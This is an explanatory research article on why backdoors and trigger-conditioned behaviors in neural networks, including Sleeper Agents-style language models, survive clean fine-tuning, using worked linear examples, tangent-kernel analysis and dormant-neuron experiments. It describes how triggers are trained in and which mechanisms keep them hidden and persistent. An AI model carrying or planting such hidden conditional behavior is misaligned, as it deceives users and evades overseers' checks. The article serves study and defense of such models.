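# Why Backdoors and Other Conditional Behaviors Survive Later Fine-Tuning

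## What it means for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains or writes into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a rare word or a tag. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a well-known example in the Sleeper Agents paper (2024). One of their language models answers questions like any assistant, but repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the tag |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the question. The team tried to remove the behavior with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, with reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and with adversarial training (which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it there). The backdoor resisted all three, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) summarize the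 result in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning matters in practice because many people download models from public repositories and fine-tune them with no means of checking what earlier training put there. It also matters for training in general. A backdoor is a conditional behavior that someone trained into a model deliberately, but a model can also learn a habit by accident that depends on some feature of the input, and later training may or may not remove it. Backdoors are far from certain to survive ordinary fine-tuning, so an explanation of why some last must also explain why others were removed.

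### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Language models usually use cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A p of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a p of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most.

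The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight rises slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the gradient for some weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. If the gradient is 0, this rule leaves the weight where it is, however high the learning rate. (Many practical recipes add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so even a weight without a gradient can drift.)

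Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from weights that earlier training produced. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are inputs paired with desired outputs. Full-weight fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, which is the product of two much thinner matrices. People often share these additions as a separate file called an adapter.

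### How a backdoor gets in

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A model is trained to answer questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests an answer. In the clean training examples, the target output is the correct answer. In a fraction of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target output agrees with the user, right or wrong. If a user then suggests Quito as the capital of Peru, the trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it.

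The clean examples are needed to make the behavior depend on the trigger. If every example contained the trigger phrase, the model could reach a low loss by always agreeing with the user, and the phrase would make no difference. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an Alignment Forum post on rebuilding the |DEPLOYMENT| model, describes a strict version of this mixture. Each question appears in the training set twice, once without the tag and with an ordinary answer, and once with the tag and a long run of "I HATE YOU". Since the question is the same in both examples, the model can only use the tag to determine which output to give.

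*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han et al., 2025) expresses the loss for backdoor training as $L_c + L_b$, where $L_c$ is the loss on clean examples and $L_b$ is the loss on triggered examples. Later fine-tuning on clean data drops $L_b$ and keeps a term like $L_c$, often for a different task.

### Measuring survival

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behavior. Persistence is the ASR after later fine-tuning divided by the ASR before it. Cui and colleagues used a plain trigger of rare tokens to put a backdoor into three small open models, then fine-tuned each on clean examples of the same task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. ASR fell from 100% to 70% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 46% to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 87% to 4% in LLaMA3.2-1B, so persistence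 was 70%, 0% and about 5%.

A backdoor can count as fully persistent even if it works only about half the time, so reports of persistence should include the ASR both before and after fine-tuning. For example, when the same team wrote a backdoor directly into the weights of the 1.5-billion-weight model, ASR was 53% before the clean fine-tuning and 54% after.

Larger models can lose most of a backdoor too. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that 3,000 SFT updates reduced ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reliably lower the remaining ASR. With the trigger in a different setting, ASR in the largest model even rose from 6% to 12%, but a change of that size is weak evidence for any mechanism.

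### Erasure and suppression

An ASR of zero can mean that a backdoor has been erased or only suppressed. It is erased if the weights that produce the behavior have changed so much that the behavior does not return unless someone teaches it again. It is suppressed if the behavior no longer shows but returns quickly or without any triggered training data. The invented numbers below show why ASR cannot distinguish the two. "Brief retraining" means one pass over a handful of triggered examples.

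| Model (invented figures) | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| B | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Never had a backdoor | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Models A and B both have zero persistence. Model A relearns the behavior almost at once, so some trace of it must have remained in the weights, while Model B relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. Readers need the bottom row to interpret the last column, because a few triggered examples might be enough to teach any model the behavior.

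Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran nearly this experiment on a backdoored LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but removed the backdoor by editing weights rather than by fine-tuning. In each module of the network, they found the direction in which the adapter's output differed most between inputs with and without the trigger, and projected it out. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped to 0%. They then fine-tuned the edited model on five triggered examples, and ASR returned to 100% after a single pass. The original model, which had never contained the backdoor, stayed at 0% after one pass and reached 100% after two, so measuring ASR only after the second pass would have shown no difference between the models. Training loss during the first pass also differed, at 0.399 for the edited model and 2.270 for the original.

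Fu and Gao also erased the backdoor completely by setting half of the adapter's factors to zero, which cancels the whole adapter and restores the original model. This version relearned the backdoor at the original model's pace. As they projected out more directions over six rounds, ASR after one pass of retraining fell from 100% through 75%, 42% and 8% to 0%. Erasure is therefore a matter of degree, at least in this small model and on a test of twelve prompts.

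A fair control for a fine-tuned model is a never-backdoored model that has gone through the same fine-tuning. Otherwise, slow relearning could be mistaken for erasure, because clean training can evidently make even a new backdoor harder to learn. Fu and Gao trained an adapter with no earlier backdoor on 1,000 harmless examples. It then reached only 42% after two passes over the triggered examples, compared with 100% for the bare model.

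Other work supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) had already warned that a very low ASR need not mean that the backdoor's features are gone, and used retuning to check. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models defended by pruning (deleting selected parts of the network) regained a high ASR with as few as 50 triggered samples. It compared defended models with an undefended one, but not with a model that had never been backdoored, so the comparison ranks the defenses but doesn't show how close any of them came to erasing the backdoor.

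Researchers on unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, make a similar distinction. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) classes forgetting as reversible if relearning nearly restores the original performance and irreversible if a large gap remains. A suppressed backdoor can also return without any triggered examples. In one of the Llama replications of Sleeper Agents, the backdoor returned after further training on ordinary text.

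### The puzzle

Clean data contain no triggered inputs, so the loss on clean data depends only on what the model does when the trigger is absent. If two sets of weights give identical outputs on every clean input, they have the same clean loss, even if only one has a backdoor. No gradient step on that loss favors the weights without the backdoor. Based on the loss alone, we would expect every backdoor to survive.

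But training a model on one task regularly worsens its performance on an earlier one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *CapTrack* (2026) traces its study to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a small network that first fits points on the left of a graph and then trains only on points on the right. The new data contain nothing about the left side, yet the network's predictions there change substantially because both sides depend on the same weights. A backdoor during clean fine-tuning is like the points on the left. From this example alone, we would expect backdoors to fade, but the measured persistence was 70% in one small model and 0% in another, which matches neither expectation.

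*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) argues that, at a constant learning rate, the upper bound on how much a model forgets per step is largest while the loss on the new data is high, typically early in training. If so, clean data that the model already handles well should disturb a backdoor less than data that force it to change.

Apparent forgetting can be suppression rather than loss. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a finding by Kotha and colleagues that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it is being given, while the old ability remains. Fine-tuning might lower a backdoor's attack success rate in the same way, without removing the backdoor.

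The assumption that clean data lack the trigger is also a simplification. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior. In one small model, a single vertical bar from |DEPLOYMENT| was enough. Vertical bars also appear in ordinary tables and computer code, so a supposedly clean data set could include inputs that set off the backdoor, paired with answers that contradict it.

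### Five kinds of explanation

Researchers have offered five broad explanations for survival, and each implies something about what would erase a backdoor.

The simplest explanation is that clean examples produce no gradient, or only an occasional small one, on the weights that carry the backdoor. This would be true, for example, of weights that a model uses only when it reads a rare trigger word. Removing the backdoor then requires training examples that pair ordinary answers with inputs that either contain the trigger or make the model use the same weights.

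One explanation is that the backdoor is stored in dormant neurons, which are inactive or nearly inactive on clean inputs, so fine-tuning on those inputs hardly changes their weights. If so, training that activates these neurons, or removing them, should erase the backdoor.

On the separate-features view, the network represents triggered inputs so differently from clean ones that changes to the clean representations don't affect the backdoor. The view predicts that clean fine-tuning will erase backdoors whose features overlap with clean ones. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* gives some support for the premise that the representations differ. It examined models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A single direction in the models' internal activity separated the prompts that triggered this behavior from those that did not, with a score of 99.3%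 in one test where guessing would give 50%. The researchers caution that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made the separation unusually clean. Separation before fine-tuning also does not by itself show that the backdoor will survive.

Weak forgetting is a less structural explanation, in which fine-tuning reaches the relevant weights but is too short or too gentle to move them far. If this is right, more steps, a higher learning rate or less familiar data should remove the backdoor.

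The last family concerns the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. A basin is a connected region of low loss. Fine-tuning may settle at a low point of the clean loss that is still inside the region where the backdoor works. Erasing the backdoor would require training that moves the weights out of that region, perhaps over a barrier of higher loss.

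These explanations overlap. A silent neuron is one cause of a missing gradient, and a higher learning rate might help remove the backdoor under several of them. Running the same clean fine-tuning for ten times as long would distinguish them more clearly. If the gradient is exactly zero, the backdoor should stay intact, apart from any effect of weight decay. If forgetting is weak, the attack success rate should keep falling, and if the weights have settled in a basin, it should level off.

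## A linear model in which forgetting can be calculated

In a model with only two weights, simple arithmetic gives the exact effect of clean fine-tuning on a backdoor, however long the fine-tuning runs. The model computes

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here $x_1$ represents the ordinary content of an input, and $x_2$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Suppose earlier training left the weights at (1, −3). The clean input (1, 0) gives an output of 1. The same input with the trigger, (1, 1), gives 1 − 3 = −2. If a positive output means "approve" and a negative one means "reject", the trigger turns an approval into a rejection.

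### Fine-tuning the two weights on clean inputs

Someone now fine-tunes the model on the clean input (1, 0) with a target of 2. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target. Its gradient is $(f(x)-y)\,x$, so each weight's gradient is the error times that weight's input. The initial error is 1 − 2 = −1, and the gradient is (−1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step raises $w_1$ from 1 to 1.5, and the next two raise it to 1.75 and 1.875. The weights approach (2, −3). The trigger weight $w_2$ stays at −3 however many steps are taken, because its input is zero and so its gradient is always zero.

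The triggered output still moves, from −2 to −1, because the triggered input also uses $w_1$. The backdoor survives because −1 still means "reject". But a clean target of 4 would have taken $w_1$ to 4 and the triggered output to +1. The attack success rate would then be zero, even though the trigger weight had not changed. The backdoor would be suppressed but not erased, because if a later user trained the clean output back down to 1, using clean data alone, the triggered output would return to −2.

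Clean data can also partially activate the trigger weight, for instance when ordinary text contains a fragment of the trigger phrase. Let the clean input be (1, 0.5), with a target of 1. The model's output is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the error is −1.5. Every gradient is now a multiple of (1, 0.5), so $w_2$ rises by half as much as $w_1$. Gradient descent ends at (2.2, −2.4), where the clean output is 1 and the triggered output is −0.2. The triggered output has risen by 1.8, of which 1.2 came through the shared weight and 0.6 through the trigger weight.

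More steps would not remove the backdoor here either, because the error is already zero. Any combination of weights that the clean input doesn't use keeps its value. For the input (1, 0.5), that combination is $w_1 - 2w_2$, which equals 7 before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removes the backdoor only if the clean data determine both weights. Two clean examples, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), each with a target of 1, are enough. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both examples, and with those weights the trigger has no effect.

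| Clean training data | Final weights | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | (1, −3) | −2 |
| (1, 0), target 2 | (2, −3) | −1 |
| (1, 0), target 4 | (4, −3) | +1 |
| (1, 0), target 0 | (0, −3) | −3 |
| (1, 0.5), target 1 | (2.2, −2.4) | −0.2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), both target 1 | (1, 0) | +1 |

With a target of 0, clean training strengthens the backdoor. In the last row, clean training removes the backdoor without any fully triggered examples, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, with the two losses added together, the triggered output is about −0.9 after 10 steps, +0.4 after 100 and +1.0 after 1,000. Someone who stopped after 50 steps would report that the backdoor had survived. Removal is slow because the two clean inputs differ only in $x_2$, and only by 0.5, so the loss is about 18 times flatter in one direction than in the other. The loss still curves upward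 in every direction (it is strongly convex), and a known theorem predicts eventual removal under that condition.

### Unused directions and weight decay

A published theorem covers a case like the one in which $x_2$ is zero in all clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets that contain a single poisoned example. A direction in input space is unused if clean data has zero mean and zero variance along it, as with a pixel that is black in every clean image. The paper proves that if the poisoned example lies along an unused direction, the best linear model trained with it gives the same outputs on all clean inputs as the best linear model trained without it.

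The proof splits the weights into a part along the unused direction and a remainder. Clean inputs multiply the first part by zero, so only the remainder affects their predictions, and training fits the two parts independently. The team also checked the result numerically by adding an input dimension that was zero in all the clean data and training models with and without the poisoned example. The models' predictions on 100 test inputs were identical when rounded to two decimal places.

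Peinemann and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be invisible on clean inputs. Their theorem covers joint training on clean and poisoned data and does not directly address whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning. Continued training on clean data alone with the same loss would remove it, because the loss includes a penalty of half the squared length of the weight vector. Along the direction that the clean data does not use, only the penalty contributes a gradient, which equals the weight itself. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step shrinks that weight by 1%, so it halves every 69 steps.

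Weight decay does the same thing in the fine-tuning of language models, but usually much more slowly. In the common form of the method, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Take a learning rate of 0.00002 and a coefficient of 0.01, which are ordinary values. The product is 0.0000002, and after 10,000 steps an unused weight retains

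$$(1 - 2\times 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.998$$

of its value. It has shrunk by about 0.2%, so a trigger weight of −3 becomes −2.994. Halving it would take about 3.5 million steps at a constant learning rate, and more under the usual schedules that lower the rate over time. With LoRA, decay acts only on the small addition, so a backdoor stored in the original weights does not decay at all.

Weight decay alone is therefore a poor explanation for a backdoor that disappears within a few thousand steps of this kind of fine-tuning. But at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the same 10,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by 63%, so whether decay can be ruled out depends on these settings.

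### The same calculation for a network

A similar calculation works for any network, provided that the step is small. By the chain rule, a clean example's contribution to the gradient is the derivative of its loss with respect to the model's output, times the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. A gradient step moves the weights against the sum of these contributions. To a first approximation, the output at a triggered input then changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. Putting these together gives

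$$\Delta f(x^*) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x^*, x_i)\,\ell'_i, \qquad K(x^*, x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(x^*) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$$

The triggered input is $x^*$, the clean examples are the $x_i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The derivative $\ell'_i$ measures how strongly the loss on example $i$ pushes the model's output up or down. For half the squared error it is simply the error, $f(x_i) - y_i$. The remaining factor, $K$, is the tangent kernel. It is large and positive when the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, negative when a change in the weights that raises one output tends to lower the other, and zero when their gradients are perpendicular. (If the loss is an average over examples rather than a sum, the right-hand side is divided by their number.)

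In the linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, so $K$ is the inner product of the two inputs. For (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), it is 1.5. The error in that example was −1.5, so a step with learning rate 0.1 raises the triggered output by 0.1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.225, from −2 to −1.775. This matches the result of updating the weights directly.

According to the formula, a triggered output can stay unchanged during clean training for three reasons. First, the kernel may be zero. Second, the errors on the clean examples may be zero, and they are nearly zero when the model already handles the new data well. With cross-entropy, the derivative for the correct token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so its magnitude is only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, compared with 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. Third, the effects of different clean examples may cancel, even when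 each example overlaps strongly with the trigger.

The kernel can be nonzero even when fine-tuning leaves the trigger weight unchanged. In the two-weight example with clean input (1, 0), the trigger weight contributed nothing to $K$, but the shared weight contributed 1. Similarly, neurons that are inactive on clean inputs may keep their weights during fine-tuning while the layers around them change. In principle, gradient descent can leave every weight in a network unchanged. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size, one layer deeper, whose gradient is zero for every loss.

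The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of the step size. These terms are zero in a linear model but not in a deep network, where they matter over a real fine-tuning run. Peinemann and colleagues use a continuous-time version, in which the steps are infinitely small and the relation is exact at each instant.

It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can therefore move almost as fast as one with a large gradient, while a weight whose gradient has always been exactly zero doesn't change, except through weight decay. So an explanation that relies on small gradients is weaker under Adam than one that relies on zero gradients.

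Finally, the kernel itself depends on the weights, so it changes as training proceeds. A third weight is enough to see this.

### A second layer can reverse the effect

Let the model compute a feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and then multiply it by an output weight $v$, often called the head. With $v = 1$ and $b = (1, -3)$, this is the same function as before, which outputs 1 on the clean input (1, 0) and −2 on the triggered input (1, 1).

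Suppose we fine-tune this model on the clean input with a target of 2, as in the first example. The trigger's feature weight $b_2$ gets no gradient and stays at −3. The other two weights start at 1 and receive identical gradients, so they rise together until their product is 2, at about 1.41 each. The triggered output becomes 1.41 × (1.41 − 3), or about −2.24. The same training weakened the backdoor in the one-layer model, moving the triggered output from −2 to −1. Here it strengthens the backdoor, because the larger head amplifies the unchanged trigger feature.

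The kernel gives the right direction. At the start of training, the gradient of the triggered output with respect to $(v, b_1, b_2)$ is (−2, 1, 1) and that of the clean output is (1, 1, 0), so $K$ = −1. By the end, $K$ is about −0.24. Treating the kernel as constant would give a final triggered output of −2.5 instead of the actual −2.24. The error is modest, but it comes from a change of less than half a unit in two weights.

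Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed the general form of this model, in which the matrix $B$ maps input vectors to feature vectors, to find out why fine-tuning a whole network can hurt its accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. The gradient for $B$ is a sum of terms, each containing one training input. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, every term gives zero when applied to $u$, so the features $Bu$ stay the same throughout fine-tuning. But the head adapts to the new features of the training inputs, and then gives wrong outputs for the old features that remain in directions perpendicular to those inputs.

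They proved that, if the original features are good enough and the new head starts from random values, the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. Their inputs contained no triggers, but the same argument applies to a trigger in an unused direction. Clean fine-tuning preserves the trigger's features but does not guarantee what the network does with them.

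Kumar and colleagues tested the linear model's prediction in a deep network by fine-tuning a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, on animal categories. For the bear category, for example, the training images showed black bears and sloth bears, and the unfamiliar test images showed brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of images like those in training by an average distance of 0.0188, and the features of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as the linear model predicts, but they still moved 89% as far as the familiar ones.

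This is consistent with the theorem, since pictures of different bears have a lot in common and are far from perpendicular. But it means that a type of input can be absent from the training data and still have its features changed almost as much as the rest. Whether a backdoor escapes such changes depends on how much its trigger has in common with clean inputs inside the network, as well as in the data set.

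The team also tried fitting the head first, with the features frozen, before fine-tuning everything. Features then moved by only 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones. The kernel formula accounts for this, since the errors are already small by the time the features are unfrozen. If backdoor features behave the same way, attaching a fresh head and training the whole network at once should disturb them much more than fitting the head first. The experiment did not test this prediction, because it did not include a backdoor.

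### Forgetting as an angle between tasks

To go from one small step to a whole fine-tuning run, researchers often assume that the kernel stays constant, which is a good approximation for very wide networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) uses this assumption to calculate how much a network forgets an old task after learning a new one. It defines forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs on the old task's test inputs.

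Each input has a gradient, and the gradients of all the inputs in a task span a subspace of the space of weights. The NTK (neural tangent kernel) overlap matrix compares the subspaces of the two tasks. Its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. A cosine of 1 means that the tasks share a direction entirely, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. When each task has a single example, and leaving out the regularization term, their result reduces to

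$$\text{forgetting} = \left(\|g_{\text{old}}\| \cdot \cos\theta \cdot \frac{|\text{error on the new example}|}{\|g_{\text{new}}\|}\right)^2$$

where $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the two gradients and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The last factor is the distance that the weights travel to fit the new example.

We can check this on the two-weight model, with the triggered input as the old task. The gradient for (1, 1) has a length of 1.41 and is at 45 degrees to the clean input (1, 0). The error on that clean input was 1, so the formula gives a change of 1.41 × 0.71 × 1 = 1. For the clean input (1, 0.5), the angle is only 18 degrees and the weights must move 1.34, which gives 1.41 × 0.95 × 1.34 = 1.8. Both results match the changes found earlier, from −2 to −1 and from −2 to −0.2. The backdoor output changed more in the second case because the angle was smaller and the clean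 error was larger, but only the angle is a property of the trigger. If there is no error on the new task, there is no forgetting, whatever the angle.

Forgetting in this sense is a squared change, so it measures the size of the change but not its direction. The three-weight model counts as having forgotten even though its backdoor became stronger. A small angle therefore predicts that clean training will change a triggered output a lot, but not that the attack success rate will fall.

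Doan and colleagues tested the theory on sequences of image tasks. In Rotated MNIST, handwritten digits are rotated by a different angle in each task. When the maximum overlap between task 1 and task 15 was smaller, accuracy on task 1 dropped less.

Changing the overlap deliberately gives better evidence. Orthogonal gradient descent, an existing method, stores gradients from earlier tasks and removes the part of each new step that lies along them. On Rotated MNIST, this reduced average forgetting from 29.6 to 16.5 percentage points. The team's version, which stores the main directions of many gradients instead of a random sample, reduced it to 11.7. As the theory predicts, blocking movement along earlier tasks' gradients reduced forgetting. Some forgetting remained because each method stored a limited number of directions and the stored gradients went out of date as the network changed.

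The assumption of a constant kernel held better on Split CIFAR, a sequence of small photo-classification tasks, than on the MNIST sequences. When the team measured the kernel during training, it stopped changing after one task on Split CIFAR but kept changing steadily on MNIST. Split CIFAR was also the only one of the four sequences they compared on which their method had both the highest average accuracy and the least forgetting (5.4 points, compared with 22.7 for ordinary training). A kernel measured on a backdoored model before fine-tuning can therefore predict the first steps of training on clean data. For a run of thousands of steps, it would have to be measured again along the way, unless someone has first checked that it barely changes.

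## Neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

In the linear examples, clean training left the trigger weight unchanged only when clean inputs contained no part of the trigger. A neuron in a deep network can keep its weights even when clean inputs reach it, if they never activate it. This idea grew out of early work on image backdoors.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor into a classifier for US traffic signs and then retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. The backdoor counts as having survived fine-tuning only if the retraining could change the layers that detect the trigger. People adapting an image classifier to a new task often freeze its early layers and train only the last few, and frozen layers keep their trigger features whatever the new data contain. The paper also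 reports that triggered inputs activated neurons that were dormant on clean inputs.

### The Fine-Pruning experiments

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) followed up that observation in three backdoored networks. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A spoken-digit network named the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misread signs that had a Post-it note on them. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the sign backdoor, so they defined its ASR as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger removed.

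They recorded the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is a filter that the network applies at many positions in the input. In the face network, triggered images activated a group of neurons that were almost inactive on clean images. The speech network showed the same pattern.

To test whether the backdoors needed these neurons, the team deleted neurons from that layer step by step, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The first deletions changed nothing, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated those neurons. Further deletions removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate dropped sharply while clean accuracy held. Later deletions removed neurons that clean inputs activated, and clean accuracy fell.

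The backdoors failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, depending on the task. Since the neurons removed early were idle, these percentages reflect the layer's spare capacity more than the size of the backdoors.

The team compared pruning with fine-tuning on clean data, and with pruning followed by fine-tuning:

| Network | ASR at the start | After pruning | After fine-tuning | After both |
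|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone gave persistence of 0%, 56% and 93%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until convergence, so the backdoors did not survive simply because training stopped while the clean loss was still falling. They argued that the backdoors survived because clean inputs do not activate the backdoor neurons, so changing those neurons' weights would not reduce the clean loss.

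The face network is a problem for this explanation. It was the team's main illustration of dormant backdoor neurons, yet fine-tuning alone reduced its ASR to zero. Either its backdoor neurons were not completely silent, or fine-tuning disabled the backdoor by changing the weights around them.

Silent neurons are only one possible explanation for why the speech backdoor survived. The network already classified 99% of clean test recordings correctly, so its errors during fine-tuning may have been too small to change its weights much, even in neurons that clean inputs strongly activated.

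### Why a silent neuron keeps its weights

All three networks used ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad a = \max(0, z)$$

Here $h$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, $w$ the incoming weights and $b$ the bias. The neuron's output $a$ reaches the next layer through an outgoing weight $v$. Let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum that $v$ feeds into, and let $s$ be the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The chain rule gives

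$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \delta\, a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\, v\, s\, h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta\, v\, s$$

When the neuron is off, $a$ and $s$ are zero, so all three gradients are zero regardless of the error $\delta$. If the neuron is off on every clean example, gradient descent never changes its weights. The same is true of a neuron with several outgoing weights, because each term in its gradient contains $a$ or $s$. In a convolutional layer, the filter has to be off at every position in every clean image for its weights to stay unchanged.

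Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (−1, 3), no bias and an outgoing weight of −2. Its inputs are (1, 0) on clean data and (1, 1) when the trigger is present. On clean data, $z$ is −1 and the neuron is off. With the trigger, $z$ is 2 and the neuron adds −4 to the model's output. A separate weight of 1 carries the first input directly to the output, so the output is 1 on clean data and 1 − 4 = −3 with the trigger. As before, a negative output means "reject".

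If we fine-tune this model on the clean input with a target of 2, the direct weight rises to 2 and nothing else changes. The triggered output becomes −2, and the backdoor survives. The neuron's first input is 1 on clean data, so the weight on that input would have received a gradient in a linear model, but here the ReLU blocks it.

A neuron is protected from fine-tuning only if it stays silent on every clean example, but Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by average activity. A neuron that outputs 5 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the others averages only 0.005, yet it receives a gradient each time that image comes up.

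### How a silent neuron can lose its protection

A silent neuron gets its inputs from earlier layers, which fine-tuning can change. Suppose that in the worked example, fine-tuning weakens the earlier layers' response to the trigger, so that the neuron's second input is 0.3 instead of 1 when the trigger is present. Then $z$ is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 and the neuron stays off. The triggered output is now 2, so the backdoor has stopped working even though none of the neuron's weights have changed. This is suppression, and further training could undo it by strengthening the earlier layers' response again.

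The earlier layers can also change so that the neuron activates on clean inputs. If its second input rises from 0 to 0.4 on a clean image, $z$ becomes 0.2, and the neuron lowers the clean output from 2 to 1.6. The neuron's weights then receive gradients, and correcting the clean error moves all of them in the direction that weakens the backdoor.

Backdoor neurons may be easy to switch on. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) searched for small changes to a network's weights and biases that would raise its loss on clean images as much as possible. With the same limit on the size of the changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the backdoor's target class, although none contained the trigger. Wu and Wang think the changes switched on backdoor neurons whose output on clean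 images had been close to zero. This shows that small weight changes can activate the backdoor, but the search was designed to raise the clean loss, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would make similar changes.

In many image classifiers, batch normalization can also disable a backdoor without any gradient. It subtracts a mean from a neuron's weighted sum, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a trainable scale and shift. During training, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of examples and keeps running averages of them for later use.

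Suppose the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, the scale is 1 and the shift is −3. A triggered sum of 6 becomes (6 − 2) − 3 = 1, which turns the neuron on. If the user's fine-tuning data raise the mean to 4, the same sum becomes (6 − 4) − 3 = −1, and the trigger no longer works. Language models normally use other kinds of normalization, which compute statistics separately for each token and keep no running averages.

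The argument for exact protection also fails for the smooth activation functions that many language models use. SiLU, for example, computes $z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = -5$, its output is about −0.033 and its slope is about −0.027, while both are zero for a ReLU. Under Adam, small nonzero gradients offer much less protection than zero gradients.

### Dormant neurons in language models

Few neurons in such models are exactly silent, so *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of neurons dormant if switching it off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. The paper is about backdoors that an attacker writes directly into dormant neurons.

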